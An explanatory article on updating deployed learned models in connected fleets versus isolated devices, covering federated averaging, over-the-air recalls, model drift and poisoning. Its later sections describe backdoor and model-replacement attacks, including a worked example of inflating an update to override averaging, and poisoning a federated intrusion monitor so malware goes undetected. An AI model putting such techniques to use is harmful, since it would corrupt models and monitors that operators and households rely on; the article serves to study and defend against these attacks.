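# Fleet-Connected or Local: Security Trade-offs in Updating Deployed Learned Systems

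## What does it mean to connect a deployed model to a fleet, or to keep it local?

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from its parameters, a large set of numbers that a training procedure has fitted to examples. A delivery robot's driving model, for example, turns camera images into steering and braking commands by arithmetic on these numbers, not by following a rule written for each image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides a model's life into two stages. In the training stage, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors on the examples. In the deployment stage, the finished model makes predictions from new data, which engineers call inference. Updating a model means training it further or training a successor, then replacing the old parameters on the device with the new ones.

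Many deployed models now run on or near the machine that uses them. The usual reasons, given in *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026), are shorter delays, lower bandwidth use and less personal data crossing the network. But each copy of the model processes only a small part of the data that all the copies process together. Operators therefore often treat their devices as a fleet, meaning all of one operator's deployed devices that run versions of the same model.

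A hypothetical company operates 10,000 delivery robots. Each robot has a driving model and a separate fault monitor, which watches the motors, brakes and driving commands and can stop the robot. One robot comes to a flooded kerb, which the other 9,999 have never seen. If the robots form a connected fleet, the company can collect that robot's record, train on it and send all 10,000 a better driving model. If each robot is kept local, only the robot that reached the kerb can learn from that encounter.

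### The upload path and the download path

A fleet connection has two paths, which carry different risks. The upload path takes data or model changes from a device to the shared pool. The download path brings new models, rules or software to the device. When the last stretch of the download path is wireless, the delivery is called an over-the-air update.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described a production system at Google that used both. An Android phone that was idle, charging and on an unmetered network reported to a server that it was ready. The server chose a few hundred phones from perhaps tens of thousands and sent each one the current parameters of the shared model and a plan specifying the computation to run. Each chosen phone trained the model on its own stored data and returned an update. If enough updates arrived in time, the server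 combined them into a new shared model; otherwise it abandoned the round. The operator later pushed the resulting model to phones for everyday use. The download path therefore carried instructions and unfinished models as well as finished ones.

On the upload path, the operator is the one who mainly has to trust others. Google's engineers wrote that much of the activity took place on devices they neither controlled nor had access to. Theirs was therefore an open fleet network, meaning one whose shared pool accepts contributions from devices the operator does not physically control. To keep impostors out, they used Android's remote attestation, which checks that a phone and its application are genuine. They conceded that this would not stop somebody from steering the model with many genuine, uncompromised phones. Conditions are often worse for devices other than phones. In *Trustworthy Distributed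 Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) point to poorly patched field devices that an adversary can physically reach. An adversary can use such a device to attempt data poisoning, which means placing false or crafted examples in training data to change what a model learns.

Uploading data also creates a risk for the device's owner, since the data may reveal where a robot went or what a person typed. Dang and colleagues distinguish servers that participants can trust outright, "honest-but-curious" servers that follow the protocol but extract what they can from the contributions, and servers that an attacker has partly taken over. The right protection depends on which kind of server the device connects to, which may be hard to tell from the outside.

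On the download path, the device is at risk. It needs updates to have integrity, meaning they are exactly what the authorised publisher released, and freshness, meaning they are current and not replays of old ones. Digital signatures and version checks help the device check both. The content must also be safe, since a genuine update can still be a bad one. A false release has much greater reach than a false contribution because it goes straight to every device that accepts it, whereas a contribution is pooled with many others and the operator has a chance to notice it before release. For this reason, Sen and Dasgupta treat a compromised update server as a way to spread malicious code widely.

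### How a fleet learns

The most direct method is to pool raw data. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a robotics paper of October 2026, tested this with up to 96 robots on tasks such as packaging phones. The robots sent in their camera images, joint positions and actions, and a human operator marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The training system learned to imitate the actions in successful attempts. It also took up to three seconds of record from shortly before a failed attempt ended, searched the pool for similar moments in successful attempts, including those by other robots, and trained more often on those moments. With 96 robots in the pool, the success rate at phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. This is good evidence that pooled experience carries over to other machines of the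 same kind, at least on a task with a clear outcome and a person on hand to judge every attempt.

Federated learning leaves the raw data where they are. Each device trains on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model to a server, which combines the changes. The rule for combining them is the aggregation rule, and the simplest is a plain average. Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Federated Learning*, set it out in a form equivalent to this:

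w(t+1) = w(t) + (1/n) × [Δ₁(t) + Δ₂(t) + … + Δₙ(t)]

Here t is the number of the training round, and w(t) is the full list of the shared model's parameters at the start of that round. The server combines changes from n devices in the round, usually far fewer than the whole fleet. Δᵢ(t) is the change from device i, which is the parameters it reached after training on its own data, minus w(t). The result, w(t+1), is the shared model at the start of the next round. Konečný and colleagues also let the server multiply the average by a step size of its choice, but they set it to 1, so the equation omits it.

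As an example of the rule, suppose that three of the invented robots take part and one parameter of the driving model is 0.50. Their training changes it by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. These changes add up to 0.06, so the average is 0.02 and the new value is 0.52. The driving model of every robot that receives the result now reflects all three robots' streets, although no image has left any robot.

The equal shares are a simplification. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which named the method Federated Averaging, weights each device by its share of the training examples. If the three robots hold 100, 100 and 800 examples, the third counts for eight tenths of the result and the parameter moves by 0.034, to 0.534. The weighting makes sense because, when every device takes part and makes just one training step, the weighted average equals the step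 a central computer would have made with all the data. In practice, devices make many steps before they report because communication is slow, and the two are then no longer equal. According to the same paper, averaging separately trained models could, in the general case, give an arbitrarily bad one, so the support for federated learning on large neural networks comes more from experiments than from proof.

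*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives typical populations of a million to ten billion devices, of which between 100,000 and ten million help train any one model. Training typically lasts a few days. Engineers then compare the candidate models, run manual quality checks and try the chosen model on some devices while others keep the old one. The operator therefore still decides which model to release after the averaging is done.

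Google has since begun to pool data in a system it still calls federated learning. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that the company's earlier system computed model changes on the phone, which limited the size of the models and forced the server to wait for phones to become available. The new production system for the Android keyboard uploads encrypted training data instead. Only approved programs, running in protected areas of the server's processors, can obtain the keys. Before uploading anything, a phone checks that the key-management software and the list of approved programs both appear in a public log. Daly and colleagues use a 2024 definition of federated learning that depends on participants' control over their data and no longer on where the computation happens. The older, narrower definition, in which devices send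 model changes and keep their raw data, is more useful for studying attacks because it specifies what the server receives. Google's new checks address whether the phone can trust the server and give no assurance that the phone's data are true.

A fleet can also improve without any contribution from its devices. Engineers can write a correction, rule or setting at headquarters, or train a new model there on their own data, and send it out. Moran (2021), in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*, an informational document from the internet's main standards body, names fixing vulnerabilities as the fundamental purpose of such updates for small connected devices, and also lists changing settings and adding functions. Centrally written updates need only the download path. A company that refuses all data from its robots for fear of poisoning closes the upload path, but whoever controls its update server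 can still change every robot.

### Monitors, and what "local" means

A monitor is a component that watches another system and raises an alarm or takes over when that system misbehaves. In the robot example, it watches the driving model and the motors and brakes that the model commands. The monitor might be a short list of fixed limits, such as a maximum speed and a maximum motor temperature, or another learned model.

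A monitor can run on a different machine from the system it monitors. Bonawitz and colleagues had phones log their state and errors to the cloud, where automatic monitors raised alerts on large deviations. The team used the logs to find problems such as phones training when they should not have been. A cloud monitor can compare thousands of devices, but it depends on the upload connection for all its data. A robot's onboard fault monitor can stop the robot even in a tunnel with no signal. Calling that monitor "local" tends to obscure the separate question of whether someone outside can alter it.

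People use "local" for at least three properties. A model may run locally, meaning the device does the inference itself. It may learn locally, using only the device's own data. Or it may be isolated, meaning no outside party can change it over a network. An ordinary product can have one of these properties without the others. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes a model that filtered search suggestions in Google's phone keyboard. Inference and training both happened on the phone, but the phones sent their model changes to a server, and Google deployed the newly trained models back to them. The model therefore ran locally, but it learned from many people's phones and could be changed from outside.

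Other combinations are also possible. A medical pump with no radio or network socket, and a model installed once at the factory, is isolated even though its model learned everything from other people's data. A robot's fault monitor might learn only the normal vibration of its own motors, yet accept new software over the air. Its learning is private, but the company, or a thief with the company's keys, can replace the monitor remotely. The 96 robots of *Learning from Fleet Experience* were not local even in the weakest sense, since their inference ran in the cloud. Isolation is what keeps remote attackers out of a monitor, and a product advertised as "on-device AI" may or may not be isolated.

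### Five regimes of connectivity

There are several workable arrangements between a permanent link and no link at all. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, sort them into five regimes, C0 to C4. They had in mind small language-model assistants in places such as ships and remote plants, but the categories fit other learned systems well enough. They say the scheme is their own proposal, not an established standard.

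| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How learning and updates reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0: cloud-connected | Persistent broadband link to the cloud | In the cloud, or partly there | Continuously, under the provider's management |
| C1: edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favours local computing | On the device, with the cloud as a fallback | By frequent synchronisation; federated learning is feasible |
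| C2: offline-capable | Operation offline, with periodic synchronisation | Entirely on the device | In scheduled windows; federated rounds are possible |
| C3: disconnected, controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | Entirely on the device | As signed files over controlled channels or media, including one-way links |
| C4: air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | Entirely on the device, with everything installed beforehand | By hand, with verification before activation |

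C0 and C1 may have the same connection and differ only in where inference runs, so the regimes do not form a strict scale. The larger change comes between C2 and C3, where routine two-way traffic stops. Federated learning needs repeated exchanges, so Feretzakis and Papaspyridis rate it as marginal in C3 and impractical in C4. The main security concern in C0 and C1 is data leaking out over the network. In C3 and C4, the main concerns are whatever people carry in, insiders, the suppliers of updates, and covert channels, which are hidden routes for getting data out of a machine that has no ordinary connection.

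CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, though people also use the term loosely for anything behind a strong firewall. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis follow the strict definition, so they place a data diode, a permanently installed gateway that lets traffic pass in only one direction, in C3 rather than C4. Their own experiment did not reach C4 either. They ran their assistant on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and cut off its network access in software. This showed that the assistant could work without a network, but they note that it did not reproduce the physical threats that an operational air gap faces.

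The hypothetical robots can fall under two regimes at once if we classify components rather than whole deployments. A driving model that works all day without a signal and exchanges data with the company every night at the depot belongs in C2. The fault monitor could belong in C3 if it runs on a separate circuit board that accepts new software only from a technician with a signed file. C4 would be hard to achieve inside the same robot. If a data cable joins the monitor's board to the driving computer, and the driving computer has a radio, the monitor has a physical connection to the outside world, even if nobody meant to use it as one.

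## What does a device lose by staying off the fleet network?

A device that stays off the fleet network gets repairs late, misses what other devices learn from rare events, and suffers from model drift, meaning that the world changes until a fixed model no longer fits it well. For example, if a robot's fault monitor takes new software only from a technician, a known flaw remains unfixed until the technician installs the update. Prompt repair requires only a download path. Sharing knowledge of rare events requires many devices to upload what they learn and the others to download the result. Correcting drift requires fresh data, which may come from the fleet, from headquarters or sometimes from the device itself.

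### Late repair

Cars are a good place to measure the delay, because US rules oblige manufacturers to count their repairs. A manufacturer that recalls a car for a safety defect must write to the owner by first-class mail and offer a free remedy. For most recalls, the owner then has to take the car to a dealership. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, turns the manufacturers' counts into a completion rate:

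completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100%

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that the major manufacturers had remedied 61% of the light vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarter of each recall. The yearly rate ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022. NHTSA (2017) also broke the rates down by component, and an article on the professional-news site Mondaq, which reproduces the agency's chart for 2010 to 2014, puts most component categories between 60% and 75%. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average of 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. These figures come from the manufacturers' own reports, which the agency has little means of verifying, but they consistently suggest that about a third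 of recalled vehicles remain unrepaired more than a year after a remedy becomes available.

Much of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of reaching owners. Vehicles up to three years old have a recall completion rate of about 87%, but older vehicles change hands, and their owners visit franchised dealers less often. NHTSA describes one manufacturer that found around 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. Delays in providing a remedy also seem to lower completion. In NHTSA's 2025 analysis, recalls with a remedy ready within 60 days reached roughly 80% completion, compared with roughly 50% when owners had to wait a year.

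An over-the-air remedy avoids most of these obstacles because it doesn't depend on a correct postal address or on the owner finding time for a repair visit. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites NHTSA officials as saying that such recalls have "very high completion rates" because owners have so little to do. The officials gave no number, and Mondaq notes that NHTSA had not published completion statistics for over-the-air recalls as a group.

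Individual recalls fill part of that gap. In 2024 Tesla recalled 1,849,638 cars because their software might fail to detect an unlatched bonnet. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) puts the number remedied at 1,829,620 in the fifth quarterly report, or 98.9%, and at 1,836,632 by July 2026, or 99.3%. The figures do not specify how the fix travelled, but Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla leads with 99% of recalls resolved via OTA updates in 2024*, from an enthusiast site, makes it fairly clear. Of the 5.1 million Teslas recalled that year, 99.23% needed only a software update and no service visit. The remaining 39,000 or so are far too few to include this recall. (The 99.23% is the share of cars for which software was the remedy, which is a different thing from a completion rate.)

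A wider set of recalls shows a similar but less consistent pattern. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 gives rates after eight quarters. Tesla's five largest recalls on the list, each of more than 29,000 cars, reached between 96.5% and 99.7%, while its seven smaller ones reached between 69.4% and 88.7%. The list does not identify the repair method, so the difference can't be credited to over-the-air delivery. Toyota's nine recalls all passed 90%, also with no method given, so a high rate alone is little evidence of how a repair was delivered. The agency warns against comparing recalls or manufacturers because parts shortages and vehicle age differ so much. However, age can explain only part of the contrast between 98.9% and 61%, since even young cars average about 87%. Remote delivery probably raises completion substantially, though nobody has yet measured by how much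 on matched cars.

Not every carmaker benefited much from over-the-air fixes in 2024. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and Jeep, carried out 72 recalls that year and used an over-the-air fix in only one, according to Carscoops. Many defects are in physical parts, such as airbags, that a software update cannot replace.

If the hypothetical company's 10,000 robots followed the car averages, a workshop recall would leave 3,900 of them unrepaired after five quarters. A remote recall that did as well as Tesla's bonnet fix would leave about 110. The first number is probably too high, because the company owns its robots, knows where they are and can order them into the depot. But central ownership does not eliminate the backlog. GAO reports that the agency that leases vehicles to the rest of the US government manages over 227,000 of them, and that almost 12% are under recall at any given time.

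### PerfektBlue, and delays that a connection cannot remove

The recall figures cover only the period after a remedy exists. A security flaw in an outside supplier's part can take much longer to reach that point. The firm PCA Cyber Security gave the name PerfektBlue to four flaws in BlueSDK, Bluetooth software that several carmakers use in their infotainment systems, the computers behind the dashboard screen.

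CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities in automotive Bluetooth systems* describes an attack in which someone within Bluetooth range pairs with the car and then exploits several flaws in sequence. Pairing requires the user's cooperation on some models but may not on others. The most serious flaw is a "use-after-free" error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, so an attacker may be able to put harmful data there. The researchers gained a command line on the infotainment computer of one Mercedes-Benz, one Volkswagen and one Skoda system, all with firmware from 2020 to 2023. From there an attacker could in theory obtain the car's location, its contacts and sound from its microphone. Reaching the steering or brakes would require further flaws and a poorly divided internal network, and the researchers did not demonstrate it.

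The repair went through several hands. In its own statement, OpenSynergy's *PerfektBlue*, the supplier of BlueSDK dates the researchers' warning to May 2024 and its delivery of patches to customers to September 2024. Yet some carmakers had not received the patch as late as June 2025, CyberScoop reports. That is 13 months after the warning and nine months after the fix. Cars from those makers could not have been safe by then, however good their wireless connection, because their makers had nothing to send. The total delay is therefore a sum:

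total delay = time to write the fix + time to pass it along the supply chain + time to install it on the device

A fleet connection shortens the last term. For PerfektBlue, the first term was about four months and the second was at least nine for some makers, so a shorter last term would have helped those makers only after more than a year.

Many parts of a connected car are off the network. In Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely*, the eSync Alliance claims that most carmakers built their update systems around the infotainment screen and the cellular unit. The controllers for brakes, steering and driver assistance come from separate suppliers, and many of them get new software only at a service, or never. The Alliance is a trade body that promotes a common system for over-the-air updates, so its members stand to gain if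 carmakers accept this claim. The claim is plausible, given how few recalls Stellantis fixed remotely, but the Alliance offers no count of controllers to support it.

PerfektBlue also shows that an attacker can still reach a device that has left the fleet network. A car that never contacts its maker still has a Bluetooth radio, and would have kept the flaws until somebody updated it by hand. Until then, its owner could reduce the risk by pairing only with known devices, as BeyondMachines' *Bluetooth vulnerabilities called PerfektBlue enable remote hacking of vehicles from major automakers* advised. A fault monitor with no radio would not have been exposed to a Bluetooth attack.

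### How fast attackers move

The cost of a late patch depends on when attackers learn to use the flaw. Counting from the day the flaw becomes known, a device is exposed for

exposure = installation time − time until a working attack exists

or for no time at all if the patch comes first. Suppose that one robot installs a patch after two weeks, and another waits nine months for a technician. If attackers need a year to build an attack, both robots are safe. If they need three months, the connected robot is still safe and the other is exposed for six months. If they need one week, the connected robot is exposed for a week and the other for almost nine months. Faster attackers hurt both, but the robot that updates slowly suffers far more.

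AI systems that find software flaws could shorten attackers' preparation in this way, and could also shorten the time defenders need to write a fix. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and patched 43 of them. This is evidence that machines can do both jobs, but only dated records of real attacks can establish the interval between the disclosure of a flaw and its use against products in service. If that interval does shrink, faster patch writing will help defenders unevenly. An AI system may write a patch in an hour, but a device off the network still has to wait for the supplier, the manufacturer and the technician with a signed file.

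A fast update channel can also deliver a faulty or hijacked release, so some operators delay updates on purpose.

### Rare events

Repair deals with faults that somebody already knows about, but nobody at the company had thought of the flooded kerb in the previous section until one robot reached it.

Suppose that an event of this kind occurs on average once per million operating hours, and that each robot works 4,000 hours a year. The expected number of events is the rate multiplied by the hours:

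one robot: 4,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.004 events a year

10,000 robots: 10,000 × 0.004 = 40 events a year

A single robot would average one encounter every 250 years, while the fleet has one about every nine days. If encounters are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance that a given robot has at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.004), or about 0.4%, and the chance over a ten-year working life is about 4%. A robot that learns only from its own experience will therefore almost certainly reach the end of its working life without an example to learn from.

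The advantage depends on how rare the event is:

| Average spacing of the event | One robot, events a year | 10,000 robots, events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 0.4 | 4,000 |
| 1 million hours | 0.004 | 40 |
| 1 billion hours | 0.000004 | 0.04 |

In the first row, a lone robot encounters the event every two and a half years, which may be enough for a person to write a rule but is hardly enough to train a model. In the last row, even the whole fleet encounters the event only once every 25 years on average, so the company would do better to imagine the event and simulate it. Pooling data is most valuable for events between these extremes.

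Forty encounters may provide fewer than forty useful lessons. If a storm floods one district, 40 robots might reach the same few kerbs on the same evening, and the pool would gain many pictures of nearly the same scene. Robots also have to recognise that an encounter is unusual. If the software marks only one in ten for upload, the company receives four a year. The phone-packaging robots described earlier avoided this problem because a person judged every attempt, but no delivery company could afford to do that on every street.

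Pooling may also reduce the harm done in the meantime. Without it, all 40 encounters each year happen to robots that have almost certainly never met the event. Suppose instead that the company pools its data and needs ten encounters before it can release a better model. It reaches the tenth after about three months, so some 30 encounters in the first year, and nearly all in later years, can happen to robots with the improved model. Whether those robots then behave correctly depends on the training, which this calculation doesn't cover.

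A robot can receive this benefit without contributing to it. If one robot accepts new models but doesn't upload its data, the pool loses one ten-thousandth of its hours, and the robot still gets a model that has learned about flooded kerbs. This works only if other robots upload, because otherwise there is no pooled data to train on. A robot that left the factory with a model trained on last year's 40 events keeps what that model learned even if it never connects again, but it misses what the fleet learns later.

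### Drift

An isolated model can become less accurate as the data it encounters changes, even though the model itself stays the same. The clearest measurements come from security software, because researchers know roughly when malware samples appeared and can train a detector on old samples and test it on newer ones.

For a long time many of them did not. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, showed that published tests of Android malware detectors often mixed samples from different dates, so that a detector could train on programs that appeared after the ones in its test. The reported scores went as high as 0.99 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of malware that the detector catches (recall):

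F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The *TESSERACT* team took about 129,000 Android apps from three years and retested three published detectors in date order, training on the first year and testing on each later month. They also kept malware at a realistic minority of the apps. Under these conditions the detectors did markedly worse than earlier tests had suggested. To summarise the decline, the team proposed the "area under time", which averages the score over the test period. With N monthly scores f(1) to f(N), it is

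AUT = (1/(N−1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N−1

If a detector scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, its AUT would be 0.7. A developer who reports AUT can't report only the good first month, but readers can't tell from it that the score had fallen to 0.5 by the third.

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months on newer apps. To correct this, they selected the new apps that the detector was least equipped to judge, had analysts label them, and retrained it. Compared with the best earlier method of this type, theirs cut the share of malware missed from 14% to 9% and the share of harmless apps wrongly flagged from 0.86% to 0.48%. An isolated phone lacks the fresh apps and expert labels that this method requires.

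Malware is close to a worst case for model aging, because attackers change it to escape detection. Streets change more slowly, and the temperature at which a motor's insulation fails does not change at all. The robots' driving model will therefore age faster than a fault monitor that checks a few fixed limits. A learned fault monitor falls in between, because vibration patterns shift when parts wear or a technician fits a new type of wheel.

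Such a monitor could adapt without a network by retraining on its own robot's data. This works if the changes are harmless. But a bearing that wears out slowly will look slightly different every week, and a monitor that keeps updating its baseline may treat each change as normal until the bearing fails. Data from other robots with the same bearing would give it something to compare against.

*DÏoT*, by Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2019), applied that idea to household devices such as cameras and smart plugs. A gateway in each home converted a device's network packets into a sequence of symbols and trained a neural network to predict each symbol from those before it. The system raised an alarm when the neural network gave a very low probability to enough packets in a short window. The gateways used federated learning to build one shared model for each type of device. In tests with more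 than 30 devices and attacks that included Mirai, malware that takes over household devices, the system detected 95.6% of attacks in about a quarter of a second. It raised no false alarms in a trial in a real smart home.

Those results are for the whole system and do not show how much of the performance came from pooling. Measuring that would require training the same detector twice, once on a single home's traffic and once on the pooled traffic, and testing both on the same later data. The case for pooling is clearer for a newly installed camera, because its gateway can download a working model on the first day. Without the network, the gateway has to collect traffic first and, if the camera is already infected, may learn the infected camera's traffic as normal.

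An offline anomaly detector has one advantage over an offline malware detector: it learns what normal traffic looks like, so a new attack can trigger it without an update. However, if it monitors a connected camera, the camera's maker may send new firmware that changes the camera's normal traffic, and the offline detector can then raise false alarms.

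## Can a few devices corrupt the model that every device receives?

A fleet learns about flooded kerbs from reports that its devices upload, but devices can upload false reports just as easily. A few devices sending false reports can corrupt the shared model under some conditions, and researchers disagree mainly about whether real fleets meet those conditions.

### Poisoned data and poisoned model changes

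In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples but not the training software. For example, someone could put misleading markings along a robot's route, and the robot would train on pictures of them using its normal software. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the training software and sends the server whatever parameter changes they choose.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, explain why an attacker can poison the data of far more devices than they can take over. Model poisoning requires the attacker to break into each device and keep control of it over many rounds. False examples don't require this, but they affect the model only through ordinary training, which limits the changes they can produce. Model poisoning has no such limit.

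Attackers also differ in the harm they want to cause. Some want the model to be wrong on many ordinary inputs, which is called untargeted poisoning. Others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) give the example of a road-sign model that reads one particular advertisement as a stop sign. Every car with that model would misread the advertisement wherever it appeared, and the attacker would not need to alter any billboards.

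Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors, because the operator's test pictures probably don't include the trigger. General damage lowers the test score, so a large loss is easier to notice, but a small one can escape attention. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model could have reached 85% accuracy may see 80% and assume that is the best possible.

### Why a plain average is fragile

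Suppose that 100 robots take part in a training round and the server takes a plain average of their changes. One robot belongs to an attacker who wants to move the model by Δ*. The attacker sends a change 100 times that size:

new model = old model + (1/100) × (sum of the 99 honest changes + 100 × Δ*)

= old model + (1/100) × (sum of the 99 honest changes) + Δ*

Averaging the updates from 100 robots divides the attacker's update by 100, but the attacker has already multiplied it by 100, so it shifts the model by the full intended amount. For example, one parameter starts at 0.50. Each of the 99 honest robots sends +0.02, and the attacker, who wants a shift of −0.30, sends −30. The average is −0.2802, so the parameter falls to about 0.22. Without the attacker, it would have risen to 0.52.

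The simplest remedy is a cap on the size of each change. If a change is larger than the cap, the server shrinks it to fit:

capped change = change × cap ÷ size of the change

For a real model, "size" usually means the length of the vector of all the parameter changes. With only one parameter, it is the change without its sign. If the cap is 0.05, the attacker's −30 becomes −0.05 and moves the average by −0.0005, a hundredth of the cap. The parameter ends the round at 0.5193, almost the value the honest robots would have produced.

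A cap slows an attacker down but doesn't remove their influence, and the damage depends heavily on how many devices they control. If the server picks the attacker's robot in every round and honest training doesn't pull the parameter back, steps of −0.0005 add up to −0.30 after 600 rounds. In a fleet of 10,000 with 100 robots per round, the server would pick that robot only about once in 100 rounds, so the same shift would take about 60,000 rounds. An attacker with 100 robots would have an average of one in each round, which would bring the time back down to about 600 rounds.

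Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the oversized change as an attack on federated learning in 2018 and called it model replacement. Their attacker trained a model that did its normal job well but also contained a backdoor, then enlarged the change so that the average was close to the attacker's model. On a standard set of small photographs, one attacker in one round made the backdoor work every time. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers made the backdoor work half the time by poisoning their model changes. Getting the same result by poisoning only the data took 400 attackers.

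*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as honest training continues. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier found that the backdoor usually lasted for many rounds, and that an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of the participants could keep renewing it.

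The size of the fleet also protects it from a lone attacker. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) puts realistic phone fleets at ten million devices or more, of which the server chooses perhaps 100 to 1,000 per round. Even at 1,000 per round, it would choose a given phone about once in 10,000 rounds, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that common tasks finish training in fewer rounds than that. The 2019 paper also describes an attacker who trains the backdoor to stay under the server's cap on update size, so the server doesn't shrink it.

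### Poisoning the monitor itself

In the examples so far, a separate fault monitor could still stop a robot whose driving model had gone wrong. That protection weakens if the monitor also learns from a fleet. *DÏoT*, the household intrusion detector described in the previous section, is such a monitor because gateways in many homes jointly train its models.

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) shows how an attacker who controls only household devices, such as cameras, can plant a backdoor in such a system without breaking into any gateway. An infected device mixes a little malicious traffic into its normal traffic. If the amount is small enough, the existing detector raises no alarm and the gateway adds the mixture to its training data. The next model then treats some of the malicious traffic as normal, and the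 gateway sends the model update to the server.

The researchers simulated this with recorded traffic from 46 household devices and from Mirai, the malware used in the original tests of *DÏoT*. On average, the detector raised no alarm until malicious traffic reached about 37% of the volume of normal traffic. The researchers divided the data for one type of device among 100 simulated gateways. When 20 of the gateways had infected devices, and malicious traffic on those gateways came to 35% of the normal volume, the shared detector accepted all of the attacker's test traffic as normal. It still recognised all of the harmless traffic correctly, so an operator who checked only for false alarms would have seen nothing wrong. When 5% of the gateways or fewer had infected devices, the attack no longer succeeded completely.

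The attacker also had to get past defences at the server. In a trial with 25 poisoned gateways out of 100, the researchers sorted the incoming models into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This removed the poisoned models when malicious traffic was at 30%, but not at 20%, where the backdoor worked fully after three rounds. Capping the changes and adding random noise didn't stop the attack either, and the heaviest noise cut the detector's accuracy on harmless traffic to 94.2%.

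The result is serious because a household whose camera was never infected still receives the corrupted detector, and its gateway will then fail to detect the same malware when it arrives. If each gateway trained its detector alone, an infected camera could corrupt only the detector in its own home.

It is unclear whether an attacker could infect a fifth of the homes, which would mean two million in a system with ten million. But *DÏoT* trains a separate model for each type of device, so the relevant fifth is of the homes with that type. A flaw in one popular camera might let malware into a large fraction of those cameras at once, since they all run much the same software. Infecting a fifth is therefore more plausible for household devices than for well-maintained phones. The attacker in the experiment also knew fully how the detector worked, which a real attacker might not.

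### How many compromised devices are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that the research literature assumes attackers far more powerful than is realistic. The attacks they reviewed assumed control of up to 25% of participants, and some defences assumed up to 50%. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers suggest that a realistic attacker could poison the data on at most 0.1% of devices, or take over the training software on at most 0.01%.

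They base these limits largely on cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and modify them, rent a network of hijacked phones, or build one by exploiting a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost more than $6 billion. Anyone with that many hijacked phones could probably make more money from stolen passwords or advertising fraud.

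To test what such an attacker could do, they simulated fleets of 1,000 to 34,000 devices, with 25 to 50 chosen in each round. They used handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and customers' purchase records (Purchase), and attacked each model with existing methods and stronger ones of their own. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies for a server that takes a plain average:

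| Data set | No attack | Data poisoning on 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning on 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The losses from data poisoning are small, but a ten-point drop on FEMNIST doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that plain averaging is highly robust. The results section also gives different numbers for FEMNIST, with accuracy falling from 82.3% by about 5 points under data poisoning and 2 points under model poisoning. The two sets of numbers can't both be right, so the FEMNIST row deserves little weight.

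The way accuracy is measured also makes plain averaging look better than it is. When 0.01% of devices are compromised and each round uses 50 devices, an attacker takes part in roughly one round in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that one such round is enough to stop a plainly averaged model from learning anything further. But they score each model by the highest accuracy it reached during training, so a model ruined in round 200 is still scored on its accuracy up to round 199. The figures therefore apply to an operator who tests the model after every round and keeps the best version. An operator who releases the last version could get much lower accuracy.

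The paper's evidence is much stronger for a server that takes a simple precaution. When the server capped the size of each change or discarded extreme values, realistic attackers lowered accuracy by no more than one point on any of the three data sets. Most losses stayed below one point even with 1% of devices compromised. The paper also reports a 5,000-round test of the strongest model-poisoning attack with 0.1% of devices compromised, ten times the share it treats as realistic. The model protected by the size cap lost less than five points.

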